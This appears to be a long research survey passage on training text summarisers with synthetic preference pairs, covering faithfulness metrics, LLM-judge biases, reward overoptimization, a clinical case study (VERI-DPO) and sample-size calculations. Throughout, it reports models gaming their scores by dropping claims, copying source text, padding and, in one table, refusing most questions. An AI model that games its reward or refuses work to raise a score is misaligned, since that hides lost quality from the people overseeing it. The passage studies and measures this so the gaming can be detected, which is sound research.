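The easiest way for a model to raise its faithfulness score is to leave out claims that might be unsupported. Suppose a summary makes ten claims and two are unsupported, so its faithfulness is 0.8. If the model learns to drop the five riskiest claims, including both unsupported ones, faithfulness rises to 1.0 but the reader loses three true facts. Counting the supported claims in each summary exposes this, because the count falls from eight to five. But the count doesn't detect vagueness, since "the patient received treatment" and "the patient received 40 mg of furosemide" each count as one claim. To detect that, someone has to list the key points of 50 or 100 test documents and count how many each model omits.

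Copying increased in Choi and colleagues' summaries over three rounds, and it also makes a summary look faithful. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in a related task, answering questions from retrieved passages. They trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model to raise the share of its sentences that a checker found supported. The last column shows how often the answers contained the known correct answers.

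| Training | Supported sentences (%) | Copied text (%) | Words per answer | Refusals (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 55.7 | 1.7 | 41.8 |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 44.9 | 59.7 | 6.1 | 43.8 |

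Every method raised the score but lowered the share of correct answers. With a penalty on copying, the model switched to another shortcut and declined most questions. DPO degraded the model less than GRPO did, but the DPO model still wrote about a quarter less and copied more, even when the two answers in each training pair contained about the same amount of copied text.

Simple arithmetic explains the pull towards copying. If a share $\rho$ of sentences is copied, and the source supports a share $s_c$ of copied sentences and $s_a$ of those the model wrote itself, the score is

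$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

People labelled one set of answers and found that 1.9% of copied sentences lacked support, compared with 12.2% of those the model wrote itself. At those rates, raising the share of copied sentences from 20% to 60% adds four points to the score, even though the model's own writing is no more reliable.

One measure of copying is the share of a summary's words that fall inside long verbatim matches with the source. A minimum match of about eight words would exclude names and stock phrases. Pham and colleagues also report the error rate among sentences the model wrote itself and the number of those sentences per answer that the source supports. Together, these two measures distinguish better writing from more copying or less writing. Both improved for every model and dataset when they changed the GRPO reward to credit only supported, informative sentences that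 the model had written itself. A summarisation team could try the same rule when scoring candidates for DPO, though the paper tests it only with GRPO.

Some copying is harmless, so it is more useful to compare a summariser with another that copies just as much. In *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues built such a control by tracing how faithfulness changes as a summariser copies more. Several methods that had reported better faithfulness did not consistently beat it. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), by contrast, faithfulness rose by a relative 30% while the measure of original wording fell by only 7%, so copying probably explains little of that gain.

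Padding, by contrast, makes a summary look complete. In the TL;DR data, the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 37.9 tokens against 35.2. Yet *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model trained on these pairs with DPO wrote summaries about twice as long as those in the data. The reward implied by DPO had little or no correlation with length on the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the trained model's own outputs. Balancing length within the pairs therefore doesn't guarantee that the model won't pad, and a team also has to measure the outputs. The most informative figure is the number of key points covered per 100 words. If the summaries cover more key points in total but far fewer per 100 words, much of the added text is padding.

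An LLM judge may also favour a style, such as longer summaries. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles by four open models. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons. When every summary had to be a tenth of its article's length, the slightly longer one still won 57%. If a trained model's summaries are longer in 70% of pairs and the judge picks the longer one 74% of the time, the model wins about 60% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.26) even when its summaries are no better. This is a worst case, because some longer summaries win because they are better.

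Judges can also favour their own output. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. A judge's own answers may deserve their high scores, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures the bias as the difference between the judge's scores and trusted "gold" judgements of the same answers. A trained summariser can be checked in the same way. If the judge that labelled the pairs gives the new model a 70% win rate, and people give it 55% on the same summaries, the 15-point difference probably comes from the judge's particular preferences.

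### VERI-DPO, a case from hospital records

VERI-DPO, a method for clinical summaries, has controls against several of these shortcuts. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write the part of a discharge summary that describes the hospital stay.

The scorer is a verifier, an eight-billion-parameter medical language model that the team fine-tuned on claims labelled by clinicians, so the synthetic pairs still depend on human labour. A program splits each summary into claims and retrieves relevant passages from that patient's notes. The verifier then labels each claim Supported, Not Supported (the notes contradict it) or Not Addressed (the notes don't show whether it is true).

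Single labels are poor. On development data, only about 29% of the verifier's most confident Not Supported flags were right, and they caught about 18% of the real cases. That is still 3.6 times better than flagging claims at random, since about 8% of claims were contradicted. The team therefore used the labels only in bulk, to compare whole summaries. With $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_C$ for the numbers of Supported, Not Supported and Not Addressed claims, and $n$ for their total, a summary's score is

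$$U = n_A - 3n_B - 0.5n_C + 0.25\min(n, 12)$$

minus penalties for repetition and for text about the task itself. Here are three invented summaries without such penalties:

| Summary | Supported | Not Supported | Not Addressed | Share Not Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 14 | 1 | 2 | 6% | 13.0 |
| Q | 10 | 5 | 3 | 28% | −3.5 |
| R | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 6.25 |

Ranking by error rate would put the short summary R first. The score puts P first, because it counts the supported information as well.

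Two summaries can form a pair only if they meet four conditions:

- Their scores differ by at least 2.
- Their claim counts differ by at most six.
- The chosen summary has at most two Not Supported claims and at most one confident flag.
- The rejected summary has at least one confident flag.

P and Q differ by one claim, so they qualify as a pair if Q has a confident flag. R and Q differ by 13 claims, so they don't qualify, and the model can't learn from them that making few claims is safe. The team generated eight candidates for each of 2,160 prompts, and 1,513 prompts yielded a pair. The verifier marked an average of 0.5 claims as Not Supported in the chosen summaries and 4.8 in the rejected ones.

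The team tested on 120 prompts from 20 patients whose records were left out of training. GPT-4o, which was not used to choose the pairs or the model, judged the claims separately. The reranking baseline generated eight summaries with the untrained model and kept the one with the best verifier labels.

| Model | Not Supported, verifier (%) | Not Supported, GPT-4o (%) | Supported claims, GPT-4o | Characters |
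|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.7 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 1,855 |
| SFT on chosen summaries | 10.1 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 1,865 |
| Best of eight | 3.4 | 8.3 | 14.4 | 1,900 |
| VERI-DPO | 1.9 | 6.4 | 14.6 | 2,159 |

Training cut the error rate by 82% as measured by the verifier and by 45% as measured by GPT-4o. The smaller figure is the better estimate. Reranking alone achieved about 60% of that reduction and nearly all of the gain in supported claims, much as selection accounted for most of the coverage gain in the political summaries. The trained model generates only one summary per prompt, whereas reranking needs eight. It may also be more faithful than reranking, but this is less certain because the paper gives no significance test for that comparison and the two methods weight the verifier's labels differently.

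The summaries also became 16% longer. GPT-4o counted 6.8 supported claims per 1,000 characters, up from 6.5, so the extra text carries information. Reranking produced denser summaries, at 7.6.

Two researchers who specialise in clinical text, but who are not practising clinicians, compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which model wrote which. In their 100 judgements on faithfulness, they preferred VERI-DPO 56 times and the untrained model 18 times, with 26 ties or other answers. On preserving important information, they preferred VERI-DPO 47 times and the untrained model 20 times. This second comparison matters because a model that became more faithful by leaving information out would have lost it.

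The gain shrank when the team, with every setting fixed in advance, summarised newer records from 1,000 other patients at the same hospital. The number of claims per summary stayed at 10.0. The error rate measured by the verifier fell by half, from 1.94% to 0.93%, but the rate measured by GPT-4o fell only from 11.2% to 10.2%. With the verifier alone, the team would have reported that training halved the errors on new patients.

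The team removed parts of the method and retrained the model. This ablation shows what the controls on content do. Each row averages three training runs.

| Pairs | Not Supported, verifier (%) | Not Supported, GPT-4o (%) | Supported claims, GPT-4o | Repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 | 7.4 | 13.1 | 0.018 |
| No limits on claim counts or repetition | 1.6 | 8.6 | 12.4 | 0.090 |
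| No limits on flags | 2.0 | 7.1 | 13.9 | 0.008 |
| Random pairs | 10.3 | 10.2 | 11.6 | 0.084 |

Without the content controls, the chosen summaries in the training pairs had 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected ones. Training on these pairs barely worsened the model's verifier score, but its summaries had more errors and less supported content according to GPT-4o, and repetition rose fivefold. The limits on flags seem unnecessary, since removing them worsened only the verifier score.

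### Gates for choosing a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from some point in training. Liu, Ni and colleagues chose the one with the lowest error rate on 48 development prompts, but considered only checkpoints that passed three gates:

- At least 80% of outputs pass a quality check.
- The average length is at least 95% of the untrained model's.
- The average summary makes at most 0.5 fewer claims than the untrained model's.

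The selected run used $\beta = 0.05$ and three passes over the data. Its error rate on those prompts was 1.6% by the verifier's labels, compared with 10.4% for the untrained model.

The gates are easy to run and reproduce, but they guard against only one kind of failure. A model that pads its summaries or copies source text would pass all three, so another team should combine them with the stopping rules on length and copied text. The claims gate was also run on too few documents. If the change in the number of claims has a standard deviation of four across prompts, its standard error with 48 prompts is about 0.6, which is larger than the gate's threshold. With 400 prompts, the standard error would be 0.2.

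### How quality rises and then falls

Too much training makes summaries worse, even when the model has no obvious shortcut to exploit. Measuring this with human judges would take a great many labels, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labels the data used to train a second, weaker reward model. Researchers then optimise against the weaker model and track the gold score. The paper covered reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling, and later studies applied similar measurements to DPO.

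In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using DPO and two related losses at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 posts with those in the dataset. The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence from the starting model grew. With a low $\beta$, most models performed best after a quarter of the first pass through the data, or about 23,000 pairs. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately.

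Chen, Yang and colleagues report the numbers for one such curve, from a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on TL;DR. They used PairRM, an automatic ranking model, to compare the model's output with 256 human-written summaries.

| $\beta$ | KL divergence | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0 | 37.5 |
| 0.70 | 3.8 | 57.8 |
| 0.50 | 5.8 | 59.0 |
| 0.30 | 10.0 | 63.7 |
| 0.10 | 26.8 | 62.5 |
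| 0.08 | 38.2 | 66.4 |
| 0.07 | 57.1 | 71.5 |
| 0.05 | 60.3 | 70.3 |
| 0.025 | 97.0 | 67.9 |

Each win rate has a standard error of about three points, so the final drop of 3.6 points could be chance. The diminishing return is clearer, since the win rate rose 26 points over the first 10 units of divergence and 8 points over the next 47.

The best $\beta$ differs between studies, so a team has to find it for its own model and data. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) also used the OpenAI summary comparisons, with another model as judge, and usually got the best results with $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1.

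A bad scorer is only part of the reason models get worse during training. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the same gold reward model to label TL;DR pairs and judge the results, so the labels were perfect by the test's standard. With $\beta$ at 0.01, most methods still peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse.

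The model can drift because the preference pairs don't limit how likely it is to write texts outside the data. Suppose the data contains two summaries of a document, and one label prefers the first while another prefers the second. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the model has changed the probability of both summaries by the same factor relative to the reference model, even if it now almost always writes a third text that was never compared with anything. Nguyen and colleagues reduce this drift by giving each pair less weight as the model becomes less likely to write its two summaries. Their version stopped drifting at a KL divergence of about 30 and kept its quality. Generating fresh pairs each round should help for the same reason. If the reference model is reset during training, drift must still be measured from the original model.

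Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that a formula from the earlier work on reward models fits the DPO curves well. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and constants $a$ and $b$, the gain is

$$d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The gain peaks at $d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$, and at $x$ times that distance the model keeps a share $x(1 - \log x)$ of the maximum gain. Stopping at a quarter of the ideal KL divergence ($x = 0.5$) keeps 85% of the gain, while overshooting to four times the ideal ($x = 2$) keeps 61%. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, and on that curve the model keeps 75% of the gain at $x = 0.5$ and none at $x = 2$. On either curve, stopping too early is safer than stopping too late.

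In DPO training, the loss and the model's accuracy in ranking preference pairs had little relation to the win rate, so they don't show when the win rate peaks. The only way to find the peak is to generate and evaluate summaries from several checkpoints, starting no later than a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Checking this early can also make it possible to stop a bad run before it finishes.

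### A test protocol

The following protocol combines the precautions from these studies. It comes after training and does not replace the earlier test of the scorer.

1. Set aside test documents, and fix the prompts, decoding settings and analysis before generating anything.
2. Score the summaries with a metric that played no part in training, preferably of a different kind. If an entailment metric chose the pairs, use question answering or a count of key points.
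3. Have an LLM judge compare the old and new models' summaries. It should come from a different family than both the summariser and the scorer.
4. Have people compare a sample blind, with separate questions on faithfulness, missing information and overall quality.
5. Run the same tests on a model trained with SFT on the chosen summaries alone.
6. Run them on the untrained model with best-of-N reranking by the training scorer.
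7. Report length, supported claims, copied text and omitted key points for every system.

The controls in steps 5 and 6 affect how the team should interpret a good result. If SFT does as well as DPO, the rejected summaries added nothing. If reranking does as well as DPO, training has only saved compute at inference. If the budget allows, a model trained on random pairs can serve as a useful third control, showing what DPO does without the scorer's signal.

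The judge in step 3 should see every pair in both orders. When Zarei and colleagues forced judges to choose between summaries of similar length, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt. The judges usually favoured the summary printed next to the article. Letting them answer "equal" and making them reflect on each criterion before answering cut these disagreements by 44% to 65%. Verdicts that still change with the order should count as ties. Consistency is necessary but not sufficient, because a judge can prefer the worse summary in both orders.

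The VERI-DPO comparison is a good example to follow for step 4. VERI-DPO sampled the cases without looking at automatic scores, gave raters the source evidence, and reversed the order of the two summaries between raters.

Someone should also read the output, because a reader can notice gaming that no metric in the protocol measures. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), two of the researchers read 200 random summaries to see whether the model was repeating topic words to earn reward, and found no such pattern. Finding no case in 200 means, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1.5%.

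### How many comparisons are enough

Many published tests are too small for the differences they report. If a new model wins 55% of 200 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{200}} \approx 0.07$$

The true win rate could be anywhere from 48% to 62%, so the result is compatible with no improvement.

Planning a test takes a slightly different calculation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate $p$ as different from 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs

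$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

| True win rate | Decided comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 65% | about 85 |
| 70% | about 47 |

Halving the expected lead roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. These totals exclude ties, so if 26% of comparisons end in a tie, as in the VERI-DPO test of faithfulness, getting 780 decided comparisons requires about 1,050 in all.

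Two people judging the same pair provide less information than two people judging different pairs. If their judgements correlate at 0.4, 100 judgements, two on each of 50 pairs, are worth about 71 independent ones. Summaries of the same patient's records are also correlated, so VERI-DPO averaged within patients before testing significance.

For a metric that scores each summary, the team should calculate the change in score for each document and then average the changes. If $s$ is the standard deviation of those changes and $\delta$ is the smallest average change worth detecting, the team needs about $(2.8\,s/\delta)^2$ documents. When $s$ is 0.2, detecting a change of 0.05 takes about 125 documents, and detecting a change of 0.02 takes 784.

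An LLM judge can cheaply make 5,000 comparisons, which cuts the margin of error to about 1.4 points. More comparisons don't reduce the judge's bias, which may be far larger. A team can reasonably have the judge compare thousands of pairs and have people label 200 of them. If people and the judge differ on those 200 by more than chance would explain, the team should trust the people's win rate, with its seven-point margin, over the judge's more precise one.

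## Quality compared with human-labelled training

Several groups have directly compared the summaries of models trained on automatically built preference pairs with those of models trained on human-labelled pairs. Nearly all of them used Reddit posts, because OpenAI's human-labelled comparisons cover those and news datasets such as XSum have no equivalent.

### One set of pairs, two kinds of labels

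In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had a language model, Google's PaLM 2 L, relabel the OpenAI pairs. The model wrote out its reasoning about the two summaries, then gave a probability that each was better. It judged every pair in both orders, and the team averaged the results. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels. They then used each reward model to train the same small summariser, PaLM 2 XS, with reinforcement learning.

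The posts, the summaries and the number of pairs were the same for both models. The two reward models started from different checkpoints, but the team's test suggests that this changed their accuracy by only about a point.

Human raters preferred the AI-labelled model's summaries over the SFT model's 71% of the time, and preferred the human-labelled model's over the SFT model's 73% of the time. When raters compared the two trained models directly, each won half the time. Both wrote longer summaries than the SFT model. After a correction for length, their win rates against it fell to 59% and 61%, and the AI-labelled model won 47% of the direct comparisons.

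Lee and colleagues read the summaries and noticed that the model trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age of 20 for a writer who never gave one, while the model trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A blind ranking of 70 examples showed no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but a test that small would usually miss a preference weaker than two to one.

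Human and AI judgements influenced both summarisers. The team picked the labelling prompt whose AI labels best matched human labels on a few thousand pairs, and used a language model to help choose each summariser's final checkpoint.

### More faithful but not preferred

Choi and colleagues claimed more than a draw. Their decoding rule, which marks beam-search summaries as chosen and random samples as rejected, produced a GPT-J model that scored higher on faithfulness than two versions trained on human-labelled preferences:

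| Training | AlignScore | FactCC | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.2 | 64.2 | 26.7 |
| PPO, human labels | 83.1 | 54.4 | 23.6 |
| DPO, human labels | 88.1 | 61.7 | 27.2 |
| DPO, decoding rule | 91.6 | 72.1 | 26.1 |

The claim does not extend to overall quality. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the decoding-rule model won 47.3% of 5,332 comparisons with the DPO model trained on human labels when both used beam search, and 50.3% of 5,962 when both used greedy decoding.

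Choi and colleagues also asked people to compare 100 pairs of summaries, and their model won 51. This is a poor estimate of readers' overall preference, because the team chose 50 pairs in which AlignScore was above 0.5 for their model's summary and at or below 0.5 for the other, and 50 in which the reverse was true. If the first kind of pair is more common, the equal split hides their model's advantage. The comparison is more useful as a test of AlignScore. People preferred the higher-scoring summary in 69 of the 100 pairs, even though the pairs were chosen for a clear difference in score.

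One of their examples shows how the two models differ. A 19-year-old woman describes kissing a friend who then says she isn't his type, and asks what he wants from her. The human-labelled DPO model wrote that she knew neither what he wanted from her nor what she wanted from him. The sentence reads well, but the printed part of the post supports only the first half. The decoding-rule model's summary covers the friendship, the kiss and the rejection, and ends with her question.

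### A wider gap with metric labels

Ye and colleagues found the same split, but much larger, using pairs on which SBERTScore and SummaC agreed. They compared models trained on these metric-labelled pairs with models trained by PPO on human-labelled preferences. The first three columns of numbers are AlignScores on TL;DR. The last shows how often GPT-4o mini preferred the metric-labelled model's summary to the human-labelled model's.

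| Model | Before | Human-labelled training | Metric-labelled DPO | Metric-labelled model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 | 40.4% |
| GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 | 39.2% |

Human-labelled training lowered AlignScore for all three models, and metric-labelled training raised it. The metric-labelled models also scored 12 to 24 points higher on FactCC than the human-labelled ones. But GPT-J's FactCC score rose from 30.9 to 34.1 after human-labelled training, so the FactCC results do not show that human labels always make a model less faithful.

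The win rates come from 500 randomly selected posts, so each has a standard error of about two points and all three are clearly below 50%. The judge's instructions help explain the low rates. Ye and colleagues asked it which summary better covered the most important points without irrelevant details, with faithfulness used only as a tie-breaker when neither summary was good. The judge's reasons showed that it preferred the human-labelled models' summaries because they contained more detail. The metric-labelled models had become more faithful partly by leaving details out.

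Length bias may also have contributed, since LLM judges tend to favour longer summaries and the team does not report how long each model's summaries were. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, correcting for length removed more than half of each trained model's lead over SFT.

### Why people reward less faithful summaries

A metric such as SummaC scores a summary only on how well the source supports it, whereas a labeller gives one overall verdict, of which accuracy is only a part.

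In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much each kind of error affects such verdicts. One group of crowd workers rated 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A second group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. A regression estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source lowered it much less.

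Labellers also overlook errors, especially in confident writing. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or assertively, and checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. Crowd workers found fewer factual errors and inconsistencies than the researchers did, and the more assertive the text, the more errors they missed. Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, although good texts may simply sound more assured. Some evidence also suggests that training on human preferences makes models more assertive, but the researchers call it preliminary because it comes from comparing models from different companies.

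These raters had no list of priorities, whereas the TL;DR labellers had paid training and a rubric that ranked accuracy third of six criteria. The labellers may therefore have weighed errors more heavily. Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) studied the labellers' choices directly in *DecipherPref*. They had GPT-4 describe the summaries in 5,000 of the OpenAI pairs by features such as fluency, length and number of unsupported facts. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each feature a strength. A feature's chance of beating another is its share of their combined strength.

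| Feature of the summary | Strength |
|---|---|
| Serves the same purpose as the post | 0.074 |
| Clear and unambiguous | 0.059 |
| Same style as the post | 0.050 |
| Fluent | 0.043 |
| No unsupported facts | 0.038 |
| Two unsupported facts | 0.014 |
| Many unsupported facts | 0.007 |

By these estimates, having no unsupported facts beats having many 85% of the time, so the labellers did care about accuracy. But serving the post's purpose beats having no unsupported facts 66% of the time, and having a single unsupported fact was not among the most or least favoured features. The estimates are approximate, because features such as fluency and accuracy tend to occur together and GPT-4 made some mistakes in tagging them. They still suggest that labellers reliably reject a summary with many errors but often accept one with a single error. Such labels do little to remove the remaining errors once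 a model rarely makes many in one summary.

The earlier formula for a scorer's accuracy gives an estimate of the difference this makes. If overall verdicts have a correlation of 0.2 with faithfulness, the more faithful summary is chosen in about 56% of pairs. With a correlation of 0.6, which a decent metric might have, it is chosen in about 70%. The net push towards faithfulness is then 13% as strong in the first case, and 41% as strong in the second, as it would be if the more faithful summary were always chosen.

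Human labels can make a model less faithful even when no labeller prefers errors. A model that learns to include more details has more chances to get one wrong, and labellers may reward the extra detail and overlook the occasional mistake. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, coverage improved more than any other quality.

### How far labellers agree

On average, two labellers agreed on 72% of the OpenAI pairs, but agreement varied widely from pair to pair. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples that 22 people judged. In one, two summaries of a post about a road trip, both fluent and on topic, got 11 votes each. In the other, one summary of a post about dating a man who is separated but still lives with his wife got all 22 votes. Researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest kind of comparison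 and about 80% on the easiest. After discussion they agreed about 95% of the time, so at least some of the disagreement came from haste or oversight rather than differences in taste.

A simple model shows what 72% agreement implies about a single label. Suppose each labeller independently picks the summary that most labellers would prefer with probability $p$. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

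$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.72$$

This gives a $p$ of about 0.83. A majority of three labellers would then be right about 92% of the time and match another person's label 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues observed 77% agreement, so the model fits reasonably well even though it treats all pairs as equally hard.

A perfect scorer would therefore match only about 83% of individual human labels. GPT-4 matched 73% in Hu, Song and colleagues' test. Under the same assumptions, that makes it right about 84% of the time, the same as one labeller. It matched 81% of the labels when the labeller had rated one summary "definitely" better, but only 61% when the rating was "possibly" better.

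Lee and colleagues report that PaLM 2 L matched 78% of human labels, and they compare this favourably with the 73–77% agreement between people. But they tested PaLM 2 L only on pairs that the human labellers were confident about, while the 73–77% figure includes harder pairs. PaLM 2 L would probably have scored lower on the full set.

People may agree even less when judging current models' summaries. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two members of the research team compared trained models' summaries of Reddit posts with the dataset's preferred summaries. They agreed on 60% of 50 comparisons, little better than guessing, while an LLM judge agreed with one of them on 78% and with the other on 66%. With only 50 comparisons, each figure could be off by more than ten points.

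To see how agreement affects training, Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models, each on a set of 2,000 OpenAI pairs. One set had the highest agreement, one the lowest, one a spread of levels, and one was random. The table gives the rank correlation between each reward model's scores and expert ratings of news summaries.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
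|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of levels | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The reward model learned very little from pairs on which people disagreed. The set with a spread of agreement levels gave the most accurate reward model on held-out human choices and the highest ROUGE scores after reinforcement learning. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that a model trained only on clear-cut pairs learns superficial differences. The finer comparisons between sets are less certain. The random set had nearly the same mix of agreement levels as the spread set, yet their correlations with factual consistency were 0.69 and 0.35, so chance alone may produce gaps of that size.

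Random disagreement between human labellers weakens the training signal without changing its direction. If 83% of labels are right, the signal is about 66% as strong as it would be with perfect labels, and collecting more pairs makes up for the loss. Shared bias is harder to fix because more labels of the same kind reinforce it. For example, two labellers may both overlook an error because the summary sounds confident, and so agree perfectly on the wrong label.

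### What the comparisons mix together

Most of these experiments are presented as tests of human against automatic labels, but the labels are seldom the only difference.

The training algorithm explains part of Ye and colleagues' result. Their GPT-J model trained on human labels was the public PPO model that Choi and colleagues had tested. In Choi and colleagues' study, DPO on human labels scored 5.0 points higher on AlignScore than this PPO model, more than half of the decoding rule's 8.5-point lead. A similar improvement in Ye and colleagues' experiment would shrink the GPT-J gap from about 12 points to about 7.

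The summaries also came from different sources. Human labellers compared summaries written by OpenAI's 2020 models and by the original posters, while the automatic pairs came from the model being trained. Such on-policy pairs usually improve a model more, regardless of who or what labels them.

The number of pairs also differs. The human-labelled sets contain tens of thousands. Choi and colleagues used one pair per post, and acknowledge that the human-labelled models had many more. Ye and colleagues appear to have generated only about 1,000 pairs per model and kept around 700 after filtering. If so, their gain in faithfulness is more impressive, but the smaller dataset may also have kept the metric-labelled models closer to their starting point.

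Banerjee and colleagues matched the two sources by cost, but their comparison varied even more factors at once. A language model wrote the synthetic posts as well as the summaries. They also began training each model with SFT on the chosen summaries from its own dataset, so one model learned to imitate much newer summaries than the other.

*RLTHF* (2025) describes a much more controlled comparison, in which models were trained with DPO on the TL;DR pairs using either human or AI labels. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, summaries from the model trained on human labels beat the SFT model's 60.2% of the time, and the model trained on GPT-4o's labels came close to that rate.

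| Study | Labels | Summaries in the pairs | Number of pairs | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | People or PaLM 2 | Same | Same | Same |
| *RLTHF* | People or GPT-4o | Same | Same | Same |
| Choi and colleagues, DPO | People or decoding rule | Different | Different | Same |
| Ye and colleagues | People or two metrics | Different | Different | Different |
| Banerjee and colleagues | People or Qwen judge | Different, as are the posts | Different | Same |

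The two studies that changed only the labels found little or no difference in overall quality. Both used a general LLM judge as the labeller, so they don't show how well labels from a faithfulness metric would have worked on the same pairs.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A team could separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the summaries by training four models with DPO. All four would start from the same checkpoint and use the same posts, number of pairs and settings.

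| | People label the pairs | A scorer labels the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Other models' summaries | A | B |
| The model's own summaries | C | D |

If each letter stands for that model's result on a common test, the average effects are

$$\text{labels} = \frac{(B-A)+(D-C)}{2}, \qquad \text{summaries} = \frac{(C-A)+(D-B)}{2}$$

The two effects add up to $D - A$, the only difference that Choi et al. and Ye et al. could measure. Suppose the win rates for A, B, C and D against a fixed set of summaries were 60%, 60%, 66% and 65%. Comparing only A with D would give the automatic method a five-point lead. That whole gain would come from using the model's own summaries, because the scorer's labels would be half a point worse than people's on average.

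The team should choose the pairs at random before anyone labels them. If the scorer first picked the best and worst of nine candidates and people relabelled only those, the human-labelled model would also benefit from the scorer's selection. A fifth model should train on labels from people asked only which summary is more faithful. Without it, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of who labels the pairs from the effect of what they are asked. Human raters should judge faithfulness and overall quality separately.

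None of these studies trained model C, so none shows how well human labels work on a summariser's own candidates. *RLTHF* and Lee and colleagues both compared A with B, and found them about equal on overall quality. The nearest evidence on the effect of the summaries comes from another experiment by Lee and colleagues. They had the small PaLM 2 XS score each new summary from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, instead of training a reward model on its labels for the old pairs. Raters preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time, or 56% after the length correction. Fresh summaries probably helped, but removing the reward model may have helped too.

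*West-of-N* (2024) is the closest test of reranked pairs. It uses a reward model to pick the best and worst of a summariser's own outputs, then adds these pairs to the reward model's training data. On datasets that included TL;DR, this improved the reward model about as much as adding human comparisons did. But the experiment did not train a summariser with DPO, and the reward model that picked the pairs had usually been trained on human labels first.

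### The case for each kind of label

The case for synthetic preferences is strongest where a good LLM judge replaces ordinary paid labellers. Even poor labels can work. PaLM 2 XS agreed with human labels only 63% of the time, but a summariser trained on its labels still beat the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on the larger labeller's. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) tests the same idea under DPO, training a weak model on some human-labelled pairs and then using it to label the rest. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), such labels sometimes match or surpass human ones. An automatic labeller can also judge new summaries in every round, which would be slow and expensive with people. For faithfulness, a metric also measures the quality that the team wants to improve, while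 an overall human verdict mixes it with other qualities.

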